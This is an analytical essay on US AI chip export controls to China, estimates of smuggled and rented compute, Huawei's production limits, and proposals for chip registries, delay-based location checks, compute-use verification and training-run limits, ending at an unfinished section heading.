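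U.S. chip export policy has changed direction several times since 2025. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule, just before leaving office, and the Trump administration declined to enforce it. In April 2025, the Trump administration stopped sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier limits, then allowed them again three months later, according to *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025). China responded by restricting H20 imports.

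### What Nvidia may sell to China now

In January 2026 BIS moved a much better chip, the H200, from presumed denial to case-by-case review. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a chip must score below 21,000 TPP and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100, so it qualifies, while Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are far over the limit. Exports of a product to China can't exceed half the number shipped to American customers, and a laboratory in the United States has to test samples before the chips leave the country. The government also collected a 25% tariff on the H200s as they passed through the United States, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

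In July, a Commerce Department official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had reached China, Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. China also required its own import licenses. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, but they had to keep most of their allowances, reportedly up to 100,000 chips each, outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

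Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips (the H200's generation) and related products to China in its third quarter. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that is about 80,000 H100-equivalents. On November 17 the company announced it had stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

At the start of December 2026, Nvidia may apply to sell China the H200 and weaker chips, but it has almost no chance of a license for anything better. It has chosen not to ship any Hopper chips to China. That could change, because Colette Kress announced the decision while she was interim chief executive, and Jensen Huang has since returned to the job. In April, he called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country".

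Until November, Chinese companies were also free to rent foreign data centers full of chips they couldn't buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center that provides significant compute to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million TPP, which works out to only about 760 H100s. Data centers already above the threshold have until mid-February to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company.

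Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt from the rental limit. This exemption weakens the limit somewhat, because a Chinese company could run its recommendation systems on rented chips abroad and use the chips it has at home for AI models.

### Moving compute and removing it

A small example shows why the type of control matters. Suppose factories in country A can make 100 chips a year and always sell out. Without controls, companies in A buy 80 of them and companies in country B buy 20. B would make another 10 in its own factories if it could import chipmaking machines, but only 2 if it couldn't.

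| Rule | Chips in A | Chips in B | World total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 80 | 30 | 110 |
| A refuses to sell B chips | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| A refuses to sell B machines | 80 | 22 | 102 |
| A refuses both | 100 | 2 | 102 |
| A caps its factories at 50 chips and sells freely | 40 | 20 | 60 |

Refusing to sell chips to B cuts its supply by two thirds but leaves the world's total number of chips unchanged. A ban on selling chipmaking machines reduces that total by eight. Only the cap on production reduces it substantially, and no government has imposed one.

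This result depends on factories selling every chip they can make. If A's companies didn't want the extra 20 chips, the manufacturer would make fewer, and the chip ban would lower the total. At present they do want them. The January rule requires exporters to certify that sales to China won't delay American orders or use factory capacity that would otherwise make chips for American customers, so BIS evidently thinks that selling chips to China can reduce the supply for the United States.

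Controls on finished chips could therefore bring AGI slightly closer, if American companies are the most likely to build it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, considers what would happen if the United States exported three million H200s to China in 2026. That is about 10% of the compute the world is likely to add this year. If the same share went to other buyers every year instead, they would reach any given level of compute about six weeks sooner. The gain would be smaller if the buyers used some of the chips for things like advertising.

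The effect of the equipment controls is harder to estimate, because nobody knows how many chips China would have made without them. Suppose Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would have produced a fifth as much compute as Nvidia this year, an invented but generous figure. The world would then have added about 3.7 million more H100-equivalents. Losing that share every year would delay world compute by about six weeks, roughly canceling the effect of refusing the H200s.

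Even six weeks may be too high. Part of Huawei's shortfall comes from the ban on selling it Korean memory, which the memory makers can sell to Nvidia's suppliers instead. ASML can also sell some of the machines it is barred from sending to China to factories in Taiwan or Korea. An equipment control reduces total chip output only to the extent that the next-best buyer makes fewer chips with the equipment than the Chinese buyer would have.

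### How much gets through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3% of the world's compute at the time and roughly a third of China's. At the top of the range, most of China's AI compute would have been smuggled.

Epoch AI made this estimate in two ways. It added up the chips reported in indictments and news investigations, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. It also estimated the size of the market inside China from the number of sellers and the volume each handled, which gave about 700,000. The agreement is encouraging, but the first method relies on a guess that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, and Epoch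 AI thinks the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

Two cases make up about nine tenths of the documented total, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other a Singaporean cloud company, Megaspeed. Prosecutors haven't yet proved most of the allegations in court, and that total could fall considerably if either case proves smaller than alleged. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents, well inside Epoch AI's range. This only partly confirms Epoch AI's estimate, because both build on earlier work by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.

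In his Senate testimony on December 3, Huang acknowledged that Nvidia chips are being smuggled: "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (quoted in Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls. McGuire considers how many chips are being smuggled the most important question of the hearings, and writes that Huang could not, or would not, answer it. Neither Nvidia nor BIS can reliably tell where a chip is after the sale, which is why some people want chips to report their location.

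Renting may have given Chinese companies more compute than smuggling did, and Epoch AI's estimate excludes rented compute. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts China's rented foreign compute at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The November rule could stop much of that growth. But these figures are very uncertain because cloud companies don't publish the amount. A blog post, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, could narrow it only to between 670,000 and 9 million.

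Smuggling chips and renting computing power weaken the controls on China but don't add to the world's total compute. Stricter enforcement would mostly send the chips to other customers.

### What China can make

Huawei will produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as last year, according to Epoch AI. Together they will have as much computing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia will ship about 5.9 million chips with the computing power of 23 million H100s, so Huawei will supply less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei's best chip does 8-bit arithmetic at about half the speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

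The controls limit both the number and the speed of China's chips. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC can, because it lacks the newest lithography machines. Epoch AI expects that gap to persist through 2030. The more immediate shortage is of high-bandwidth memory. Chinese companies saw the December 2024 rule coming and delayed its effect by stockpiling more than 10 million foreign memory stacks, enough for one to two million chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

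In September, Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad because Chinese customers wanted more of them than it could supply, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

Satellite images show evidence of the shortage. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. They used the images to count the cooling units on each building, worked out how much heat the units could remove and therefore how much power the computers could use, then estimated which chips Huawei had available when each building opened. The total is about 7% of Colossus 2's computing power, or closer to 5% using Epoch AI's September estimate for that Memphis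 site.

Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centers in China. Cottier and Bye found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, when its fifth AI building should open.

China has plenty of data-center space but few AI chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the country's data-center capacity of all kinds at over 24 GW, compared with 56 GW in the United States. That is more than 40% of the American figure, while China's share of AI compute is far lower. If Chinese counties began turning away data centers as American ones do, AI development there would hardly slow, because developers could put their few chips in other buildings. Chip supply limits China's AI development in a way that siting restrictions have not yet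 limited anyone's.

### How followers advance with less compute

The compute gap has not produced an equally large gap in models. Everlyn and colleagues place China "at the frontier of the global model race", and Chinese developers release many of the strongest open models. They have worked hard on efficiency, and SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* describes methods they use to serve more customers per chip, such as processing many requests together. But it reports that using Huawei chips delayed DeepSeek's next model. DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run on them even with help from Huawei's engineers, so it went back to Nvidia. The controls slow individual Chinese developers, even if efficient methods make up part of the loss.

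Followers also save compute through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The follower sends the stronger model many problems, collects its answers, often with the reasoning written out, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This gives the follower finished examples of good reasoning, which the stronger model's developer had to use compute to discover through trial and error.

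DeepSeek measured the advantage in its 2025 paper on its R1 model. It trained one copy of a mid-sized open model from Alibaba using reinforcement learning, so the copy had to find good solutions itself. That copy solved 47% of the problems in a difficult American high-school mathematics contest. Another copy, trained on examples generated by R1, solved 73%.

Chip controls don't prevent distillation, because the follower only needs access to the stronger model's answers. Developers can ban it in their terms of service, block suspicious accounts and hide their models' reasoning, but they want to sell answers to as many customers as possible. A tenfold lead in compute may therefore give a much smaller lead in capability.

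However, distillation is mainly a way of catching up. A follower still needs a capable model to start from and enough chips to serve its users, and it can't copy abilities that no other model has yet. If the leading American developers slowed down, Chinese developers that rely on their outputs would soon have less to copy and would need more of their own compute to keep advancing. A unilateral American slowdown therefore has a better chance of slowing the whole field than it would if the two countries developed AI independently.

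### Could a wider lead make a slowdown affordable?

Some people who want to delay AGI support export controls because an American government is more likely to accept a pause if it expects to be ahead when the pause ends. The United States has roughly 36 million H100-equivalents, if it still holds 72% of the world's compute. Using only domestic memory, Huawei might make 1 million a year by 2028, and at that rate it would need 36 years to match today's American stock. Adding three million imported H200s a year would cut that to nine years. These figures leave out other Chinese chip designers and smuggled or rented chips, but they show how much longer a pause could last with the controls than without them.

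The American lead might not last into the 2030s. In an optimistic scenario for China's memory industry, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. At that rate, it would take two or three years to match today's American stock. The controls cover most of the period before AGI if it would otherwise arrive around 2030, but they might not if it would arrive in 2038.

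A lead also doesn't slow AI unless whoever holds it uses it to slow down. American developers have so far used their extra chips to go faster. BIS justifies the controls as a way to preserve American leadership in AI, and a government that values the lead for its own sake may be reluctant to give it up for a pause.

Critics argue that the controls will eventually destroy the lead by forcing China to build its own chip industry, and there is some evidence for this. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips now run popular models and are beginning to train them. According to Epoch AI, this could build on itself as developers who move work onto Huawei's chips find faults in its software and Huawei fixes them, making the chips more attractive. Selling China H200s would weaken that process by giving developers less reason to put up with Huawei's software.

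But China seems determined to build its own chips whatever the United States sells. It restricted H20s after Washington allowed them, and it admitted H200s only in small numbers. The controls may have strengthened a policy that China would have followed anyway, while denying it the machines and memory it needs to build the chips. Through at least 2028, it looks as if the lack of machines and memory will hold China back much more than the stronger policy will help it. Huawei could catch Nvidia by then only if Epoch AI's estimates for Huawei were wrong by more than a factor of 20.

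The critics' case is stronger on politics. Each round of controls gives both governments another reason to treat AI as a contest. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows that at the December hearing, the committee's Republican chairman and its top Democrat both described the flow of chips to China as a danger to national security. Each country may be unwilling to limit its own compute while it believes the other is trying to win, although a country that is far behind might gain more from an agreement.

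Equipment controls have barely reduced world chip output so far, but they help people who want a slowdown by keeping a cap on that output possible. Huawei accounts for only about 3% of new compute this year, so a cap would still cover nearly all production if China refused to join. The cap would achieve less if China could make more chips without foreign machines or memory, and restricting the machines makes that harder.

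## How can AI chips be counted and located?

A cap on chip production would need inspectors at only a few factories. A limit on how many chips a country or company may run is harder to enforce, because inspectors have to find the chips. A construction site is easy to see, but an observer on the road can't tell whether the finished building holds 50,000 AI chips or 100,000. Suppose two countries agreed to run no more than 10 million H100-equivalents each, and inspectors could count them only to within 10%. Either country could hide a million H100-equivalents, more than half of what OpenAI was using in December 2025.

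Governments could count new chips fairly accurately with ordinary methods, and software can show roughly where in the world a chip is. Equipment to show what owners are doing with their chips is much further from ready.

### Sales records and a chip registry

Chips are easiest to count at the factory, since TSMC knows how many it has made. The records get worse as chips pass through server makers and resellers on their way to data centers. Caro (2026), in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, argues that Nvidia grew rich without knowing where its chips went. The upper end of Epoch AI's estimate of chips smuggled into China is more than five times the lower end, which gives some idea of how much the sales records leave out.

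A chip registry would track each chip after its first sale. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes a registry as a list of each chip's serial number, the company that bought it, and the site or country where it is installed. Owners would report every resale, move and disposal, and the regulator would compare the totals. Suppose factories have registered 1,000,000 chips, and owners report 900,000 installed, 50,000 in warehouses or in transit, and 20,000 scrapped. That leaves 30,000 missing, and the regulator can use their serial numbers to look up who bought them. Phone networks already use a similar system, in which every mobile phone has a unique number and a network can refuse to connect a phone whose number is on a list of stolen ones.

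A registry's weak point is the chips that companies sold before it opened. If the world's compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, those chips will make up 38% of the total after one year and 6% after three. But a limit on compute is meant to stop that growth. If a government opened its registry on the day it froze the number of chips, none of the chips would be in it, and officials would have to find and list them all. A registry is therefore much more useful if it starts a few years before the limit. This gives people who don't think a limit is justified yet, but might later, a reason to want a registry now.

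### Inspecting declared sites

Someone has to check that what owners report is true. Under an inspection system, owners would declare each data center and the chips in it, and inspectors would visit and compare serial numbers with the list. They wouldn't need to look at every chip. If a share *p* of the listed chips is missing, a random sample of *n* chips will reveal at least one gap with probability:

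1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 1% of a site's chips are missing, checking a random sample of 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. The required sample size is about the same for a site with 20,000 chips as for one with a million, so inspecting the largest campuses would take little more work than inspecting ordinary ones.

An inspection works only if the owner can't prepare for it, because an owner who knows the date has time to make the site match its paperwork. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the pending American bill on chip tracking calls for "periodic" audits, which don't have to be surprise visits. Nuclear inspectors make unannounced or short-notice visits as well as scheduled ones.

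Checking chips from the list also can't reveal chips that aren't on it. To find those, inspectors would have to choose racks at random and check whether the chips in them are listed. Finding an undeclared data center relies instead on satellite images and power records.

### Locating a chip by how fast it replies

Inspectors can't be everywhere, so several groups want chips to report their locations. GPS can be accurate to a few meters, but satellite signals often don't reach the inside of a data center, and IAPS notes that equipment to fake them costs as little as $200. Location readings based on cell towers and Wi-Fi are also easy to fake.

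IAPS prefers to measure delay. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server times the reply. The signal has to travel there and back, so a reply after *t* seconds means that the chip is no farther away than:

distance = *t* × signal speed ÷ 2

Light in optical fiber travels at about 200,000 km per second. A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore places the chip within 1,000 km of the server:

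0.01 × 200,000 ÷ 2 = 1,000

A few specialized links, such as microwave radio, carry signals at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km per second. A cautious regulator would use that speed instead.

| Reply arrives after | Chip is within, by fiber | Chip is within, by the fastest possible link |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 100 km | 150 km |
| 5 milliseconds | 500 km | 750 km |
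| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 20 milliseconds | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |

These distances are maximums. A reply can't travel faster than light, so a fast one proves that the chip is nearby. But network congestion, a roundabout cable route or a deliberate pause can make a chip seem farther away than it is, so a slow reply proves very little.

Singapore is an easy case because it is about 2,000 km from Hainan, China's southernmost province. A chip in Singapore should reply to a trusted local server within a millisecond or two, while a chip in Hainan would need at least 20 milliseconds by fiber, or 13 by the fastest possible link. Hanoi is harder because it is only about 140 km from the Chinese border. A chip in Hanoi would have to reply within 1.4 milliseconds to show that it was in Vietnam, and ordinary network equipment can use up most of that time, so the trusted server would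 have to be very close to the data center, possibly in the same building.

Using several servers narrows the area, because the chip has to be within range of all of them. IAPS estimates that delay-based methods are precise to between 10 km and 1,000 km, depending on the calculation and the number of servers. That is precise enough to tell most countries apart, as export controls require. These methods can't show whether a chip is in a declared data center or in a warehouse across town, so a cap on compute inside the United States would still depend on inspections.

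The test also locates whatever device holds the secret key, so it is only as reliable as the key's protection. IAPS thinks that moderately or highly capable adversaries could still manipulate the results, for instance by using private lines faster than the regulator assumes. But it expects that adding a registry would make large-scale cheating impractical for most non-government groups. The registry shows which chips should be responding, and investigators can visit the last known address of any chip that stops responding or whose delay suddenly changes.

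IAPS estimates that a software system for this method would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The method probably wouldn't require new hardware in the chips, so a software update could add it to some chips already in use.

### Seeing what the chips are doing

Enforcing a cap on the number of chips requires only counting them. Enforcing a limit on training runs also requires knowing something about what the chips are doing, because developers use the same chips for training and for serving customers. Developers won't simply let inspectors look at the data passing through those chips, since it includes customers' conversations and the developers' most valuable secrets.

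One proposed solution comes from Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The design is for rivals such as the United States and China, and it assumes that each expects the other to cheat and to steal secrets. It works in four steps:

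1. Simple devices called network taps copy the data moving between the servers.
2. The taps compute a hash of each record, which is a short code that changes if the record changes at all and from which nobody can recover the record. Inspectors receive the hashes, and the owner keeps the data.
3. Later, the inspectors choose some of the hashes at random. The owner has to load the matching records into a sealed computer system with no outside connection, where a new hash will expose any record that the owner has altered.
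4. The sealed system reruns the work to confirm that the records explain what the chips did. It then gives the inspectors only an answer that both sides agreed on in advance, such as whether the chips were training a model or running an approved one.

The sampling arithmetic from site inspections applies here. If 1% of the records come from forbidden work, checking 300 of them at random has a 95% chance of exposing it. Cankaya expects that a government won't cheat in secret if the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the harm it would suffer if caught, exceeds what it hopes to gain. It can also leave the agreement if it doesn't mind getting caught.

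The harder problem is that neither side can trust a chip the other has made, since it might contain a hidden flaw. Cankaya proposes having separate devices from different supply chains do the same calculation, then comparing the results. Guards, cameras and sensors would watch for tampering and signals leaking out of the building.

False alarms could also be a serious problem. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of workloads a day, so an error rate of one in a million would produce several false alarms daily. A country might be accused of cheating because of a real malfunction, or claim a malfunction when caught cheating. The two sides would need to agree on a procedure for investigating each mismatch, which Cankaya does not specify.

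Cankaya wants a system that technicians could add to existing data centers within weeks or months, using parts already on sale. It should cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. With computing hardware at $30 billion per gigawatt, those limits are $3 billion and $300 million per gigawatt. These are goals for a system that a government could not buy in time to limit training runs in 2027. Cankaya still calls the design a draft and expects critics to find flaws in it before anyone attacks a working version in a laboratory.

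Cruder measurements, such as a data center's total training FLOP or the share of its compute that goes to training, might be ready sooner, but Cankaya doubts that they would catch covert development. That doubt seems right for a rule about which models a company may run, but a rule that only limits how much compute a country has could rely on a registry and inspections, without network taps.

### The Chip Security Act

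The American government is close to requiring some of this for chips sold abroad. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026. By July, lawmakers were trying to attach it and two other export-control measures to the annual defense bill, and Beijing had denounced the effort (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott endorsed the chip measures (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*).

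On December 8, a senior House Republican released the text of a defense bill that would require businesses to track their chips, and the House could vote on it that week (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). Congress passes a defense bill nearly every year, so some form of tracking will probably become law.

In June, Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan proposed an amendment that would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI chips that go abroad (Huizenga 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). The mechanism could be an on-site audit, a written assurance from a trusted company that controls the chips, a location check based on signal delay, or anything else the department found convincing. The department could choose different mechanisms for different countries and might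 never require location checks.

Huizenga's version is weaker in places than the one the committee passed in March. The March text, which Rehman quotes, required the final rule to include a duty to report chips that fail their checks, while Huizenga's says only that the rule "may" include one. Huizenga's text would also let the department waive any requirement that put too heavy a burden on American competitiveness. Negotiators have since softened another chip measure in the defense bill, so the final terms on tracking may differ again.

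The bill's deadlines are long if AGI is coming soon. If it becomes law this month, the first mechanisms might not be mandatory until December 2027. The department would then have until late 2028 to study stronger ones and two more years to require them, which could take until the end of 2030. In the AI Futures Model, the Automated Coder arrives that same year if compute keeps growing as expected.

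Huizenga's text exempts chips in the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute. For anyone who wants to limit compute, this exemption is probably the most important provision. The text lets the department keep a record of the location and user of every exported chip, which would be a partial registry. Rehman wants that record to be mandatory because it could later help verify a treaty, but even a mandatory record would leave out most of the compute that a treaty would have to cover.

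The bill also doesn't direct the department to require a "kill switch" or other feature that could stop a chip from working. But in 2025 its cosponsor Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and a former physicist, told Reuters that he planned a bill to keep unlicensed chips from starting up. He now intends to propose in the new year that operating advanced chips require a license, with a check before a chip can connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). If a law like that also covered chips in the United States, the government could limit compute directly by refusing to issue or renew licenses.

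### Nvidia's tracking tool

Nvidia has started tracking some of its chips without waiting for Congress. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool for customers to monitor their chips across several data centers. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reported that on November 30, 2026, Nvidia made the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States.

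*Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the tool estimates location from signal delay and the servers' self-reported data, and that it covers more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia will also inspect sites in person, according to *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026). A new compliance chief will report to Jensen Huang and the board, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

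This is the largest use of chip tracking so far, but it covers a small share of the chips in use. 100,000 chips is less than 2% of the about 5.9 million AI chips Nvidia is shipping this year. The rule leaves out American cloud companies, which own most of the world's compute. Nvidia also runs the tool and makes its money by selling the chips, so a government that relied on the tool would be trusting the seller to report its own customers.

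Little public evidence shows how well location checks work. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, points to working prototypes on Nvidia H100s. These show that the software runs, but regulators would also need to know how often it wrongly flags a compliant data center and how often it misses a chip that someone has moved. Nvidia has confirmed that Fleet Intelligence could indicate which country a chip is in, but wouldn't say whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

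### How much compute could escape?

Some people who favor limits claim that about 99% of the compute that matters for AI sits in large sites that owners could declare. This is plausible, since AI chips are expensive and use so much power that owners have good reason to put them together. But outsiders have located far less than 99%. The sites that Epoch AI covered in September held less than half of the world's AI compute, and the rest was in smaller data centers or in large ones Epoch hadn't yet covered.

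Even if the claim is right, the other 1% is about 500,000 H100-equivalents, not far below the 620,000 that SpaceXAI was using in December 2025. Chips spread across thousands of small sites are much less useful for training than the same number in one building, because the connections between sites are slow. Missing 1% is therefore tolerable as long as the chips stay scattered. A registry could help by showing when one buyer was collecting chips from many sellers.

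Older chips would normally stop being a problem within a few years as operators replaced them, but a limit that made new chips scarce would give owners a reason to keep the old ones running longer. Inspectors would have to count by hand any chips whose identity couldn't be verified electronically.

Phones, laptops and gaming computers are the most disputed case. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that rules can leave these devices alone. He is defending Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a US–China agreement to register AI chips and the data centers that hold them. An AI chip such as the H100 costs about $40,000, so nobody would own one unknowingly. Linking many weak chips together works badly because they have too little memory and spend too long waiting for one another. The largest successful training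 run spread across separate places reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and even that run used AI chips.

Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. Alexander thinks that only a government could gather so many, and that it couldn't do so secretly.

Critics reply that the distinction between AI chips and consumer hardware won't last, and that a government that starts by registering data centers will end up regulating laptops. Plan A partly concedes this. If production of consumer hardware were on course to reach about twice its current level, governments might have to tax the hardware or make manufacturers redesign the chips so that they couldn't train AI. Alexander expects production to reach that level in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, or sooner if AGI speeds up the economy. He argues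 that even then nobody would need a license for a laptop.

Better algorithms could cause problems sooner. If they cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, then after three years only 0.2% to 0.4% of the world's devices could match today's frontier. A limit on compute would probably slow this progress but wouldn't stop it. Gaming cards are also closer to data-center chips than Alexander's price comparison suggests. Nvidia's RTX 4090, which launched at about $1,600, does roughly a third as much arithmetic as an H100, though it has much less memory and no comparable fast link to other cards. Huizenga's text exempts chips not designed or marketed for data centers, so a warehouse full of gaming cards could fall outside it.

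Exempting consumer hardware looks safe for a limit that lasts a few years. A limit meant to last for decades would probably have to cover consumer hardware eventually, so people who object to that have a fair reason to be wary even of an initial limit that exempts it.

### Privacy, cost and the industry's objections

The methods expose very different amounts of information. A location check reveals roughly where a chip is but not what it is doing. A registry reveals how many chips each company has, which developers now mostly keep secret from their rivals. Monitoring how chips are used could reveal far more if it failed, so Cankaya's design keeps the data inside the building.

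Alexander compares Plan A's chip rules with those for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies have to register and accept inspections, yet a month's supply costs about $14. He admits that the system is a great nuisance for doctors and patients and sometimes causes severe shortages. He guesses that Plan A would make AI chips one of the most heavily regulated industries in America but would hardly affect anyone outside it. He adds that the January 2026 rule on chip sales to China already requires chipmakers to check who their customers are, and that few people called that a surveillance state.

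This comparison works for registration and inspections, but it is weaker for another part of Plan A, which would eventually let either the American or the Chinese government halt the chips in any data center. No drug regulator can switch off a medicine after a patient has bought it. A shutdown feature would also be an obvious target for hackers, and businesses that depend on AI would have to trust both governments not to misuse it. The Chip Security Act avoids these problems by leaving such features out. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a draft of the act that also put off more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down remotely, until officials had studied whether they were workable.

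The chip industry's main objection is that the technology isn't ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia among its members, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says that when he discussed the requirements with Nvidia's representatives, they told him "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to a request to confirm his account, according to Newsroom America. Foster isn't neutral, but independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that much of the necessary technology was already in Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers has since made it hard to argue that the tracking requirements are infeasible.

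Trade associations also want proof that location checks work at a global scale before Congress requires them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this a Catch-22 because the same groups oppose the deployment that would provide the proof. The industry's concern about error rates is still reasonable, since wrongly flagging 1% of 5 million chips would give investigators 50,000 false leads. Huizenga's text allows a gradual rollout, which could start in the countries where smuggling is most likely and would test the system without that risk.

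The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government only $12 million through 2031, mostly for about ten extra staff at the export-control agency. It also estimates that companies would spend less than $214 million a year supplying the government with information. That figure excludes the cost of tracking the chips, because the office doesn't count new conditions on an export license as a mandate. IAPS's estimate of under $1 million for a location system suggests that software checks would add little, though audits of hundreds of foreign data centers would cost more.

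Foreign customers might also avoid chips that report their location to an American company. For now they have few alternatives to American chips, since Huawei can't make enough AI chips even for China. If Huawei begins exporting in large numbers, some buyers may choose its chips instead, and a registry run by the United States alone would cover a shrinking share of the world's compute.

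## What would a limit on training runs have to cover?

A government can know how many chips a developer has and still let it use them all for one enormous training run. Several laws already impose extra duties on developers whose runs exceed a certain size, measured in FLOP, but a developer that meets those duties can train as large a model as it likes. A cap would forbid runs above a set size. No government has one, and the proposals for one show that it would have to cover much more than the run itself.

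### The thresholds in law

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, both use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

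Under the New York law, every developer above the threshold must publish reports on its models and report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also register with the state and publish a safety framework. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). Illinois has a similar law that takes effect in 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Neither these laws nor the EU's threshold caps the size of a training run.

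A fixed threshold also covers more developers every year. By Epoch AI's estimates, the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. On current trends, there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. In October, David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser, objected that a draft federal bill with a 10^25 FLOP threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He is probably right about the trend. But better methods also let developers build more capable models below the threshold, so it can cover too many companies and still miss dangerous models.

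Two newer proposals would let officials impose limits and decide how much compute is too much. New York's RAISE Act 2.0, introduced at the end of October, would allow a state office to restrict the compute that developers use for training and automated AI research when it considers this necessary to reduce catastrophic risk, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). In Congress, a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, require developers to keep capability growth or development inputs within set bounds. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) rates it the strongest of three federal bills but notes that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

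### The MIRI draft

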